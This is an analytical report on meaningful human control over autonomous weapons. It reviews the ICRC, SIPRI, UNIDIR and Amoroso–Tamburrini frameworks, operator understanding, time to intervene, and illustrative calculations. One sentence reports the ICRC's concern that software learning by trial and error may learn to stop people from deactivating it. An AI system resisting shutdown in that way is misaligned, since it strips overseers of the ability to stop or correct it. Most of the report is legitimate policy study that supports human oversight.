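- **Changing rates.** Traffic differs between night and market day, and people run when shooting starts. Somebody also has to estimate the rate. If the true one is three times higher, the 95% falls to 86%.
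- **What the weapon would do.** A person on foot may be in little danger from a weapon that looks for tank engines, unless the tank is close by. The relevant rate is that of civilians who match the target profile or come within range of the blast.

These are reasons to replace the formula with local data, but they do not undermine Article 36's point about predictability, which needs only the argument that larger areas contain smaller ones. The step from predictability to control is less secure. A weapon with an hour to run might wait until a vehicle has left a village, while one with five minutes would have to strike or abort. If the operator has a live link, a longer run also gives more time to notice that something is wrong. A large operation can even be more predictable in total than a small one. A commander might forecast very accurately that about 5% of a thousand strikes will go wrong,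 but that forecast would not show whether any particular strike is lawful.

"Equal complexity" is the weakest part of the claim, since Article 36 gives no way of measuring it. The ICRC offers only the comparison that engineers find it much easier to make an aircraft's autopilot predictable than a self-driving car, partly because the air is a simpler environment. An assessor could start by counting how many objects per square kilometre match the target profile and how many arrive each hour. This would miss some kinds of complexity, such as deliberate decoys, but two assessors could at least compare their counts.

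### Three things an operator has to know

Operator understanding is a particular person's ability to say how the system works, when it will fail, and what is going on around it, with the information and time available in actual use. A system can be transparent without its operator understanding it. The ICRC describes rule-based software as relatively transparent to someone who has the source code, but a gunner has neither the code nor the time to read it. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* says that users cannot understand an opaque system well, and so cannot predict the effects of using it.

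Explanations can help operators at different times. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a UNIDIR study based partly on interviews with engineers and psychologists, Puscas (2022) distinguishes a display that shows what the machine is doing now from an account, given afterwards, of what it did. Only the display can help with the current engagement, but the later account helps an operator build a better mental model for the next one.

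A crew that understands how the system works can predict what the weapon will do with a given radar track. The candidate indicator is the percentage of these predictions that turn out right. Pentagon policy requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, but Puscas warns against reading this as a call for simple screens. Many of the specialists she cites think that a tidy display often only hides the system's complexity.

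An operator may know every mode and menu without knowing which conditions make the sensor unreliable. Part of the problem is that operators' knowledge comes from engineers, who, one expert told Puscas, tend to highlight where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses. Studies of automated cars have found that crashes cluster around the transition between partial and high automation, when drivers believe the car is handling more than it is. A tester can measure how well an operator knows a system's weaknesses by planting false alarms in an exercise and recording the percentages of false alarms rejected and real threats accepted. Both are needed because an operator who rejects everything would catch every false alarm.

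Psychologists call an operator's understanding of the scene situation awareness and divide it into three levels. A commander perceives the location and type of each aircraft, comprehends what their presence means for the mission, and projects what they will do next. An examiner can test this by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screen, asking about each level and scoring the percentage of correct answers. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner. Puscas attributes this partly to an overcomplicated display that gave the crew the impression the airliner was descending towards the ship, and partly to too much confidence in Aegis.

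The Tornado case shows that a training certificate can prove little about whether operators will recognise a system's errors. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the board of inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained. Their training, however, had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms, and it taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news release from DVIDS, reports that American investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The crew presumably had valid certificates, but they lacked practice in recognising when Patriot was wrong.

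A certificate shows that an operator met the standard of a particular course on a particular date. At best, it is evidence that the operator understood how the system works, and it covers failures only if the course taught them and the examiners tested for them. It cannot cover the scene, which is new each time. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of Patriot, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Puscas). By that standard, a state could certify a whole regiment and still field weapons that nobody is really supervising.

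Certificates also go out of date, and may do so quickly if the system learns. Puscas describes how the operator's mental model, the facts on the ground and the machine's own model all change at once. By the time a system reaches the field, learning may have made it different from the one the operator trained on. An assessor should record how many days have passed since the operator's last test and whether the software has changed since then. A certificate that lists the software version, the region and scores for planted failures would be much better evidence than one marked only "qualified".

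### Noticing, judging, acting and stopping

Time to intervene is the interval between the first sign that a person could act on and the last moment at which stopping the weapon would still prevent the harm. It is enough only if four things fit inside it. The operator has to notice the sign, judge what it means, and give the command, and then the system has to respond. What an assessor wants to know is the margin:

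margin = time available − (noticing + judging + acting + system response)

All of these times are in seconds. Lists of criteria often require that the weapon can be switched off, which is easier to check. The ICRC goes further, holding that supervision works only if the operator has continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a permanent communication link or physical controls.

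A stop button can fail at each of the four stages. The operator may not notice anything wrong because a mistaken engagement looks the same on the screen as a correct one. The screen may show an alarm but not the information the operator needs to judge it. The button may be within reach while the radio link to the weapon is down or jammed. Or the command may arrive promptly but have no effect because the missile has left the launcher and cannot be recalled. The ICRC adds that software that learns by trial and error may learn to prevent people from deactivating it. Stopping an automated system is also sometimes dangerous in itself, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot without knowing what the aircraft is doing and crashes it.

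Noticing is probably the stage at which planners most often overestimate operators. According to Puscas, people whose only job is to supervise cannot stay constantly attentive and should not be expected to. She quotes an expert's description of command centres where something suddenly happens after a long quiet period, and the operator struggles to make sense of it however good the interface is. Selection and training help somewhat, but error rates still rise the longer operators watch. British military researchers have suggested giving operators things to search for on the screen, and others propose regular prompts to check the system's status. Mica Endsley, whose work underlies the three levels of situation awareness, told Puscas that operators need meaningful tasks.

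As automation becomes more reliable, the person watching it becomes less likely to be aware of critical information or able to take over when it fails. An assessor who scores reliability and time to intervene separately could easily miss this effect. For example, a new version of the software might fail half as often but add ten seconds to the time a bored operator needs to notice a failure.

For the same reason, the average intervention time is a poor indicator. If crews need 19 seconds on average and have 23, a fair number of attempts will still come too late. A better indicator would be the time within which 95% of attempts succeed, measured with unannounced alarms several hours into a shift.

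The sources give different figures for how much time the Patriot crews had in 2003. The UK Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage the Tornado. Puscas, discussing that incident together with the later loss of an American F/A-18, says operators had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution. The figures may measure different things, such as the whole engagement and the final countdown, or they may come from different incidents. A longer wait might have saved the Tornado, since the inquiry thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

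Defence against missiles is the hardest case. The radar of the ship's gun discussed earlier detects a missile 9 kilometres away. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the gun has to open fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away. An operator who wants to check the target and hold fire if it is friendly needs 19 seconds: 4 to notice the alarm, 12 to judge it, 2 to act and 1 for the gun to respond. Against a missile flying at 300 metres per second, the operator has about 23 seconds, which leaves a margin of 4. At 900 metres per second, the operator has less than 8 seconds and is 11 seconds short. If the faster missile flies so low that the radar detects it only at 3 kilometres, the operator has about one second, which is less than it takes to notice the alarm.

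The ICRC has suggested designing autonomous weapons so that they always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before they attack. That would work for a munition circling over a road, but for the ship's gun in the last example, it would mean letting the missile hit. A faster button or a better screen wouldn't help much, because the missile's speed and the radar's horizon limit the time available, so the crew has to make any decisions earlier. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen describes how operators of the naval guns Phalanx and Goalkeeper set minimum and maximum values for the speed and angle of approach of the objects the guns will engage. People supervise the guns and can physically disable them, but the guns would also destroy a friendly aircraft that fell within the limits. For the first shot, an assessor would often have to record a time to intervene of zero, and then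 examine who chose those limits, who switched the gun to automatic, and what they knew about the aircraft nearby.

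## The SIPRI–ICRC framework: limits on the weapon, the setting and the operator's role

When a missile arrives too fast for anyone to stop the first shot of a ship's gun, people can control that shot only through limits they set beforehand. In June 2020, Boulanin and colleagues published a general framework for substituting one kind of control for another in this way. It divides control into measures on the weapon, its setting and the operator's role. If one kind of measure is weak, the commander has to make the others stricter.

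Of the four authors, Vincent Boulanin and Moa Peldán Carlsson worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armaments and arms control, Neil Davison worked at the ICRC, and Netta Goussac, a lawyer, moved from the ICRC to SIPRI in 2020. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the project. Much of the material came from a workshop in Stockholm on 17 and 18 June 2019. The authors thanked 29 speakers and participants, including Richard Moyes of Article 36, so the framework is not wholly independent of the earlier lists. The conclusions are the authors' own, and the participants did not have to endorse them.

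The experts at the workshop disagreed about what the law requires. Some thought engineers might one day build weapons good enough to need little human control during an attack. Others held that the law requires people to judge context and value however good the machine becomes. Both groups accepted that users should, at a minimum, control the weapon's parameters, its environment, and the interaction between people and machine, and these became the framework's three parts. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because anyone who expects technology to solve the problem can treat the controls as temporary and relax them as weapons improve.

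The participants also worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, in the air, at sea and under water. The organisers varied the setting, including whether civilians, or soldiers who had surrendered or were too badly wounded to fight, were or might be present. They also varied the target profile and the weapon's sensors, communication links, physical effects, loitering time and reliance on machine learning. The published study lists these variables but does not describe the scenarios or record which controls the participants chose for each, so nobody can rerun the exercise and compare answers.

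### What the user must have

For Boulanin and colleagues, all the measures serve two requirements. Users must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, which means understanding both the weapon and the place. They must also exercise judgment and intent over the use of force in each attack, which means having effective influence over what the weapon does. "Users" covers everyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack.

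A commander can meet one requirement without the other. One who launches a well-understood weapon out of routine, without considering whether this attack is lawful, has certainty but has not exercised judgment. The reverse is true of a commander who deliberates for an hour and then launches a swarm whose behaviour nobody can foresee.

The requirement of human judgment rests partly on ethics. If only results matter, a weapon that harms fewer civilians is better, whoever or whatever picks the targets. But many people also want a person to have reasoned about the decision to kill and to be answerable for it. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a strict version of this view would require human reasoning about every use of force, which would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that strike unoccupied military objects such as incoming missiles. Their own requirement is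 looser because it applies to each attack as a whole, and one attack may include several strikes.

### Limits on the weapon

The weapon's parameters include the type of target, the target profile, the area and time of operation, the physical effects and the fail-safes. Engineers fix some of these in the design, and users set others before launch.

An assessor has to check the target type and the target profile separately, because a weapon meant for tanks may have a profile loose enough to match tractors. Designers can narrow a profile by combining several measurements, but even a very precise profile cannot capture a change in a target's legal status. Boulanin and colleagues therefore worry about any profile that covers vehicles that both soldiers and civilians use, unless someone can reliably keep all civilian vehicles of that type out of the area. Programmers can also add a no-strike list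 of places such as schools and hospitals, though this depends on an accurate map.

Users can limit where and for how long a weapon operates, either through its software or directly. They can fix a gun in one place, steer a vehicle by remote control while its gun operates autonomously, or switch the weapon on for only a few minutes. To understand the weapon's physical effects, users should at least know the type and number of munitions it can deliver.

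A fail-safe makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself when something goes wrong, such as when the weapon leaves its permitted area, exceeds its time limit or malfunctions. It can respond only to conditions that engineers defined in advance and that the weapon can measure. The weapon can easily detect that it has crossed a boundary, but not that the soldiers in a vehicle have just decided to surrender.

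### Control of the setting

Users can also change the setting in which the weapon operates. At sea and in the air, they can declare and enforce zones that exclude civilian ships and aircraft. On land, they can put up barriers and warning signs or broadcast spoken warnings. Crews of air defence systems already use radar and radio to keep civilian traffic away while the weapon is active.

Armies fenced and marked minefields because nobody can supervise a mine. According to Boulanin and colleagues, these measures did not do enough to reduce the danger to civilians, and states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. A sign is a weak control because the user can't tell from it whether anyone has walked past. An assessor should therefore check both whether a boundary exists and whether someone watches it.

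These controls also suit defenders much better than attackers. A warship's crew can warn aircraft away, and a garrison can fence off its base. An army that sends a loitering munition over enemty territory usually cannot clear the ground below. It can only choose a place where it expects to find no civilians, and that choice is hard to separate from the limit on the area where the weapon may operate. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap. An assessor could therefore count the same ten-square-kilometre restriction twice, as a limit on the weapon and as a control on the setting.

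### The operator's role

The remaining measures concern supervision, intervention and training. A supervisor's link, display and physical controls can vary widely in quality. One operator may have live video of the target and its surroundings, while another has only a symbol on a radar screen. The delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and a longer delay means less direct control. Boulanin and colleagues also borrow a four-step scale of human involvement in choosing targets, with the warning that operators can end up approving targets without properly checking them.

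They cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for how many people are needed to run robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. One flying munition with one payload would need three people, and ten of them would need 21. This is the closest the study comes to a numerical threshold, although the study uses it only to argue that one operator is not enough. Applied literally, it would make swarms much less appealing.

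Training has to prepare operators for rare situations as well as the weapon's usual weaknesses, and it has to continue after they qualify because skills fade without practice.

Boulanin and colleagues are wrong to say that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision, because they count landmines as autonomous weapons and accept that landmines cannot be supervised. The ICRC (2021) wrote more cautiously that a person supervises almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time.

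### Choosing a mix

An assessor chooses between these measures by examining the weapon, the environment and the users, and then how they affect one another. The table lists the characteristics in Boulanin and colleagues' model and some of the adjustments they recommend.

| Part of the model | Characteristics to examine | Example of a weakness | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Target type, effects, mobility, sensors, complexity, running time | It must run for a long time | Narrower profile, smaller area, fail-safes, control of the setting |
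| Environment | How far users can predict, observe and control it, and how far an enemy can interfere | Civilians may arrive unnoticed | Tighter limits on the weapon, closer supervision |
| Users | Physical and mental abilities, understanding of the weapon, division of tasks | Many missiles arrive faster than people can react | Stricter limits on the weapon and the setting |

Some weaknesses in one row cause weaknesses in another. A complex weapon is harder to predict, and it is also harder to supervise, because the operator cannot easily tell a fault from normal behaviour. Adding a supervisor therefore helps least with complex weapons, even though they seem to need supervision the most. Dividing the work between several people can help, but only if each has a clear task and they do not all assume that someone else is in charge.

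*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* allows only some substitution between the three types of control, and suggests that most situations will probably need all three. For weapons aimed at objects, it suggests that tight limits on the weapon and the setting might occasionally make supervision unnecessary. It suggests this would not work for weapons aimed at people, since a soldier can surrender at any moment. How far a score should let one type of control offset another is a separate question.

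Engineers have to build in the off-switch and the adjustable limits, planners have to set them for the mission, and users have to apply them in the attack. Boulanin and colleagues insist that human involvement at the earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article by an ICRC legal adviser for a military readership, concludes that in practice autonomous systems may have to operate at human speed.

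### An anti-radar weapon with a jammed link

A hypothetical loitering munition carries a small warhead and homes on the signals of one type of air defence radar. The target is military by nature, so its legal status will probably not change during the flight. The munition finds radars with a radio receiver, which cannot detect people near the antenna, but it also has a camera and a link to an operator.

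The environment is less favourable. The munition will fly over enemy territory, which the attacker cannot fence or clear. A drone photographed part of the area that morning. The enemy has jammers and may set up decoy transmitters. The users are a trained operator who watches only this munition, a second person who monitors the area, and a safety officer.

While the link works, the operator can supervise loosely as the munition flies to the area and closely once it is armed and searching. The commander might allow it to search 100 square kilometres for two hours, because the operator can check each radar through the camera and call off the strike if an ambulance is parked beside it.

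If the enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer look or call off the strike, and no one can shrink the area or shorten the search. The crew must therefore program the replacement limits before launch. Boulanin and colleagues make the general point that users have to plan for an enemy who can force them out of the loop by jamming, and have restrictions on targets and a fail-safe ready.

The crew could programme the munition to abort whenever it loses the link. This keeps a person involved in every strike, but the enemy can defeat the weapon with a jammer. Or the crew could let the munition continue under tighter limits. It might search only the 10 square kilometres the drone photographed, for 20 minutes, make at most one strike, and destroy itself over empty ground if it finds nothing.

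The tighter limits cut the product of area and time from 200 square kilometre-hours to about 3.3. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 0.01 civilian arrivals per square kilometre per hour, this raises the chance that no civilian enters from about 14% to about 97%. The limits make an arrival unlikely, but they don't let the operator respond to one, as the camera would have. They also don't protect against a decoy transmitter on an apartment block, unless somebody recognised the building in the morning's photographs.

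The framework calls for the commander to tighten the limits when supervision may fail, but it does not specify whether 10 square kilometres is tight enough, or whether 30 would have been.

### No thresholds, weights or scores

The framework as a whole gives no minimum values for its measures, no weights for comparing them and no procedure for combining them into a verdict. Boulanin and colleagues explain that their scenario exercise produced no single combination of controls that would fit every situation. They also thought it might be counterproductive to write criteria for control in technical detail. They preferred rules about kinds of weapons, the circumstances of use and the need for supervision, which would remain valid as technology changed.

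Caution about numerical limits is understandable, but weapons treaties sometimes use them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. The ICRC cites this treaty as a useful precedent for autonomous weapons. It isn't obvious why nine submunitions should be acceptable and ten should not, but anyone with access to the weapon can count them.

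Published cases could have substituted for thresholds. If the study had recorded that most participants accepted an underwater weapon operating in closed waters for an hour but rejected the same weapon operating there for a week, a later assessor could have judged where a new weapon fell between the two.

### The ICRC's positions of 2021 and 2025

From 2015, the ICRC urged states to agree on limits but left open whether these should be binding law, policy standards or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it favoured binding law. It named the 2020 study among the sources of its position, which restates the three types of control as proposed rules. The ICRC's October 2025 paper keeps the same structure but changes several of the conditions.

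| Subject | ICRC, 2021 | ICRC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Prohibit | Prohibit; weapons that use machine learning are likely examples |
| Weapons that target people | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Types of target | Limit, for example to objects that are military by nature | Only objects that are military by nature |
| Time, area and scale | Limit all three | Limit all three, including the number of engagements |
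| Setting | Limit, for example to places without civilians | Only places without civilians or civilian objects |
| Supervision | Ensure effective supervision and timely intervention | Ensure both as far as feasible; otherwise require self-destruction or self-neutralisation |

The two prohibitions exclude some weapons from the balancing exercise. In the 2020 study, machine learning was mainly a reason for stricter controls elsewhere. By 2025 the ICRC regarded weapons that incorporate it as likely candidates for a ban, so limiting them to a small area and a short running time may no longer be enough to make them acceptable.

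For the remaining weapons, the conditions on targets and setting became stricter, but the condition on supervision became looser. The looser condition suits weapons that fly beyond radio range, but self-destruction is a poor replacement for an operator because it only limits how long the weapon can make a mistake and doesn't prevent one in the first minute.

The ICRC partly closes this gap by comparing weapons. It holds that a technical feature such as self-deactivation does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If a commander could feasibly have used another weapon that allowed someone to intervene and so reduced civilian harm, the law may require the commander to use it. An assessor would then have to know which other weapons were available at the time, and inspecting the autonomous weapon would not show that.

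The ICRC says its proposals largely follow current practice, in which armed forces mostly use these weapons against military objects, for short periods, in places without civilians and under supervision. As with the list by Horowitz and Scharre, rules drawn from practice will tend to approve existing weapons. But the ICRC warned that practice could change quickly, because a software upgrade or a new doctrine could make many remote-controlled weapons autonomous. An approval would therefore have to name the software version and the permitted uses.

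Neither document proposes numerical limits on how long a weapon may operate, how large an area it may cover or how many engagements it may carry out. In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General called on states to conclude negotiations on binding rules by 2026, but the Geneva talks still have no mandate to negotiate them.

### SIPRI's later exercises

In SIPRI's separate follow-up study, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) concluded that compliance with the law depends on people being able to foresee a weapon's effects, operate it in line with the rules on attacks, and trace what it did back to those responsible. The traceability requirement goes beyond the two requirements of 2020 because it concerns what investigators can establish after the attack.

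Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac also found no general answer in the law to how much human involvement is required. States that take the law to regulate only the effects of an attack can accept any division of labour between humans and machines that produces lawful results, but states that think it also requires human judgment cannot accept every such division. Much the same disagreement arose at the 2019 workshop, and better measurement of weapons would not settle it.

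*Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) again uses scenarios, and this time they are published. On 22 and 23 January 2024, SIPRI brought experts from six continents to Stockholm, most of them lawyers who specialise in armed conflict. They assessed hypothetical loitering munitions designed for places where communication is impossible. The basic anti-tank model could search 20 square kilometres for two hours and recognised targets with 85% accuracy in clear conditions.

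Most participants tolerated this weapon against tanks in an area without civilians. More than half thought no autonomous weapon should attack objects that are military only because of how someone is using them, such as pick-up trucks carrying gun turrets. Participants split evenly over a weapon that would search for soldiers in trenches for up to 20 minutes. Everyone rejected one that would attack civilians whose posture and weapons suggested they were about to fight. About half considered machine learning unacceptable even when it raised accuracy to 95%, and nearly all would rule out a weapon that keeps learning after activation.

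Many participants considered 85% accuracy too low in any setting, while others thought that strict limits could compensate for it. A rough calculation supports the second view, at least in an empty area. Suppose the software correctly classifies 85% of tanks and 85% of all other vehicles. If an area contains ten tanks and nothing else, the weapon will identify eight or nine of them, with no civilian vehicles to misidentify. If 100 civilian vehicles are also present, it will misclassify 15 of those as tanks, so about 64% of the objects it treats as targets will be civilian. Raising the accuracy to 95% would still leave that share at about 34%, while keeping civilian vehicles out would reduce it to zero.

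The calculation also shows why an assessor cannot score the weapon and the setting separately. In SIPRI's scenario, the anti-tank weapon's accuracy drops to 65% in cluttered surroundings. With the same ten tanks and 100 civilian vehicles, about 84% of the vehicles it identified as tanks would then be civilian. The participants agreed that accuracy of 50% or less would probably make a weapon indiscriminate everywhere, but this threshold is too low to be very useful.

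A more promising result concerned combinations of the main sources of unpredictability, which Bruun sorted into the system, the target and the environment. Most participants found a scenario problematic or impermissible once it involved more than one of these. A reviewer could count the sources in each scenario, although Bruun does not propose this. The basic weapon, used against tanks in an empty area, would score zero. A version with machine learning, searching for tanks between two villages, would score two and fail. The count would be easy to apply but very coarse, since one possible passer-by would raise it as much as a crowded market.

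SIPRI also gave the participants a form, close to a checklist, that lists 11 measures under the three headings from 2020. The measures include limits on the weapon's area, exclusion zones and the ability to deactivate. For each measure, the expert writes yes or no and may add an example. Two experts could both write "yes" beside a time limit while one has 20 minutes in mind and the other two hours.

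## Requirements that vary with target, place and mission

The SIPRI–ICRC framework leaves each commander to find a suitable mix of controls. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), wanted states to settle much of this beforehand by agreeing how much human control each kind of use requires. On their view, a ship that shoots down missiles in the open ocean need not meet the same standard as a weapon that hunts vehicles near a town.

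### Why a single standard fits badly

Amoroso and Tamburrini considered a loose, a strict and a middle standard, and thought none of them would work for every weapon. The loose standard came from the Dutch government, which held that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack. This may be adequate for deliberate targeting, in which planners choose known objects in advance. It is poorly suited to dynamic targeting, in which the weapon pursues whatever targets appear, because nobody can influence the weapon after launch, yet the state still owes a duty of care to any civilians it encounters.

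The strict standard would forbid all autonomy, including Phalanx, Iron Dome and the German MANTIS system, which shoot down incoming missiles or shells. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, no state had challenged these systems on legal or ethical grounds. Rejecting the standard for this reason has the same weakness as Horowitz and Scharre's list, because a lack of objections from states is poor evidence that operators control a weapon.

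For missile defence, Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted a compromise in which the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can veto. For attacking weapons, they feared that ever faster machines would reduce this supervision to a formality. They also cited evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's choices too much, which gets worse when a person's only job is to override decisions the machine has already made.

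### Three roles for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore began with the reasons for wanting a person involved, and derived three roles from them.

A "fail-safe actor" is a person who stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or causing excessive harm. The argument for this role has two premises. The law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh proportionality and take feasible precautions, and machines make different mistakes from people. Researchers looking for images that would fool recognition software got it to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon could have a better overall record than soldiers and still make an error that any soldier would have caught, so leaving the soldier out might breach the duty to take precautions. The argument is sound, but it supports human involvement only where the person can see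 the error in time.

The "accountability attractor" is someone a court can hold responsible. International criminal law punishes individuals, generally only if they acted with intent or knowledge. Amoroso and Tamburrini used the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not occur without that order. In a cluttered battle, the commander often cannot tell whether the situation is relevantly similar to the planned one. If the weapon then makes a bizarre error, the commander can plausibly plead that nobody could have foreseen it. The programmers, the manufacturer and the weapon reviewers can each say they played only a limited part, so perhaps no one is guilty. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's view, making the state pay for the damage would not fill this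 gap in criminal responsibility, because compensation and punishment serve different purposes.

The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks the worry disappears if conscientious commanders deploy these weapons only where they can tell that killing would be permissible. Amoroso and Tamburrini replied that this assumes knowledge that commanders lack in complicated settings. Burri's answer still works as a moral judgment, since a commander who launches a weapon without being able to foresee its effects deserves blame, but it is less useful to a prosecutor who has to prove intent or knowledge.

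The "moral agency enactor" role, which is based on human dignity, ensures that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, argues that even in war a killer must acknowledge the victim as a person, and that when a machine chooses the target, nobody has decided that this person should die. Burri compares the machine to a lion hunting its prey, which shows no disrespect to anyone. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, this reduces a decision to kill to a check that the target is legitimate. This role has the most contested premise of the three. It also has little bearing on a gun that destroys only missiles, which helps to explain why the type of target matters so much in Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules.

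They wanted all three roles filled in every use of force. Only the way of filling them may vary.

### Levels, rules and exceptions

To describe the variation, Amoroso and Tamburrini took a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey and modified it slightly:

- **L1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** software suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
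- **L3:** software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
- **L4:** software selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can override or abort.
- **L5:** software selects and attacks targets using goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, and nobody takes any further part.

Only L4 and L5 involve an autonomous weapon system as this report uses the term. At the other levels, a person chooses or approves each target.

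An if–then rule sets the level of human control that the law would require for a given use of a weapon. Its conditions describe what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. "What" covers whether the mission is offensive or defensive, whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic, and whether the targets are people, occupied objects or empty ones. "Where" covers the presence of civilians, friendly forces and hostile machines, and how quickly the scene may change. "How" covers the weapon's sensors and software, including any ability to learn, loiter or operate in a swarm. In the paper's example, if a weapon is exclusively for defence against objects and its surroundings are "sufficiently structured", then an operator must supervise it at L4.

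Where no rule applies, the weapon must operate at L1 or L2. Only an international agreement can create an exception to this default, and Amoroso and Tamburrini suggested three:

- L4 for weapons that only defend against objects.
- L3 for deliberate attacks, because planners have already chosen the targets and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
- L3 for attacks on people or occupied objects in "fully structured" places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. The operator can then check whether anyone has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

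Loitering, swarming and machine learning are all reasons to return to L1 or L2. The paper considers L5 incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on time and space are so tight that the choice of target still traces back to the operator.

Some weapons look more autonomous than they are. A crew might fire a salvo of missiles at a particular line of enemy tanks and let the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini put this at L1, because the crew chose those tanks. If the crew instead marks an area on the map and the missile attacks any suitable vehicle it finds there, the missile chooses the target. They called this a borderline case and advised against making an exception for it.

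### A ship at sea and a road near a town

Two invented cases show how the rules work.

| | Ship defending itself | Weapon near a town |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Defensive, against whatever arrives | Offensive, against vehicles it finds |
| Targets | Missiles with nobody aboard | Military vehicles with crews |
| Place | Open sea, no civilians nearby | A road that civilians also use |
| Technology | Fixed rules, short range | Circles for 30 minutes, learned image recognition |
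| Minimum level | L4 | L1 or L2 |

The ship fits Amoroso and Tamburrini's sample rule, so its gun may fire by itself under supervision. But the operator has too little time to stop the first shot against a fast missile, so the gun is nominally at L4 and effectively at L5. They conceded that some defensive weapons must act faster than people can react. They could still approve the gun under their allowance for tightly limited L5, because it reaches only a few kilometres and the crew can switch it on for minutes at a time. The justification would then rest on those limits, with the operator's veto adding little.

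It is also unclear whether the gun is "exclusively" for use against objects, since it would fire at a crewed aircraft within its limits. A reviewer who judges the gun by its purpose would apply the exception, but one who judges it by what it can hit might not.

The weapon near the town matches none of the exceptions, so the default applies. At L2 the operator might see four vehicles on the screen, work out that one is a farm lorry, and choose among the others. If the enemy jams the link, the weapon is not allowed to attack. This is stricter than the SIPRI–ICRC approach, under which a commander could prepare for jamming by limiting the weapon to a smaller area and a shorter search.

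Small changes to the case expose gaps in the rules. If the software finds only one vehicle, "choosing" from its list is the same as approving its selection, so L2 becomes L3. If planners picked out a particular vehicle park the day before, the exception for deliberate attacks calls for L3, but the weapon still loiters and relies on machine learning, which call for L1 or L2. Amoroso and Tamburrini did not say which rule takes priority. Since they wanted every reasonable precaution, a reviewer should probably apply the stricter level.

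### Classifying the context

States would write the rules, but an officer would have to decide during an operation whether a particular stretch of sea is "sufficiently structured". Amoroso and Tamburrini offered no measure of structure. Their term is open to the same objection they made earlier in the article to Sparrow, who defined autonomous weapons as "sufficiently complex" without a measure of complexity. The officer also has a motive to judge the setting structured, because that permits looser supervision.

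They proposed requiring states to notify one another of any exception they wanted, write it as a rule, and justify it. A treaty would also need transparency duties and verification procedures. These measures would open the rule to scrutiny much more than the officer's judgment. A shared set of worked cases might make that judgment easier to examine. UNIDIR has compiled realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, listed four workshops where Geneva delegates could practise on them. If delegates classified the same scenarios differently, negotiators would know which terms to define.

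A correct classification can also go out of date. Amoroso and Tamburrini noted that the Harpy NG, an Israeli anti-radar munition, can search for up to nine hours, and that an enemy might move a radar next to a school or hospital in that time. At L1 to L3, a person looks at the target before each attack and may notice the school. At L4, the supervisor has to spot changes in the setting while watching for the machine's errors. A ship could sail from empty water into a shipping lane with its gun still on automatic. Amoroso and Tamburrini did not say when a crew must classify the setting again.

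States could make each exception expire. Permission for L4 might lapse after an hour, or when radar detects a civilian ship or aircraft within 20 kilometres, and the gun would then need approval for each shot. Navies would rightly object that a gun waiting for approval cannot stop a fast missile. A workable rule would have to specify whether the crew should accept the risk of a missile hitting the ship or the risk of the gun hitting civilians.

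### Do the exceptions swallow the rule?

A rough count suggests that the three exceptions might cover most kinds of use. Four of the listed features combine to give 16 kinds: offensive or defensive, deliberate or dynamic, against occupied or empty targets, and in structured or unstructured surroundings. A few of these, such as a deliberate defence against missiles, hardly ever occur. If missile defence has to take place in structured surroundings, as in the sample rule, the exceptions cover 11 of the 16.

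The default still applies to all four kinds of dynamic attack in unstructured places, which include the most dangerous uses, and to dynamic, offensive attacks on empty objects in structured places. The second case looks like an oversight, because the exceptions would let an operator merely approve an attack on a crewed tank in the desert, while an attack on an unoccupied radar beside it would need L1 or L2. The sample rule has a similar problem with Iron Dome. The paper treats it as acceptable, but it protects towns, which are hardly structured surroundings.

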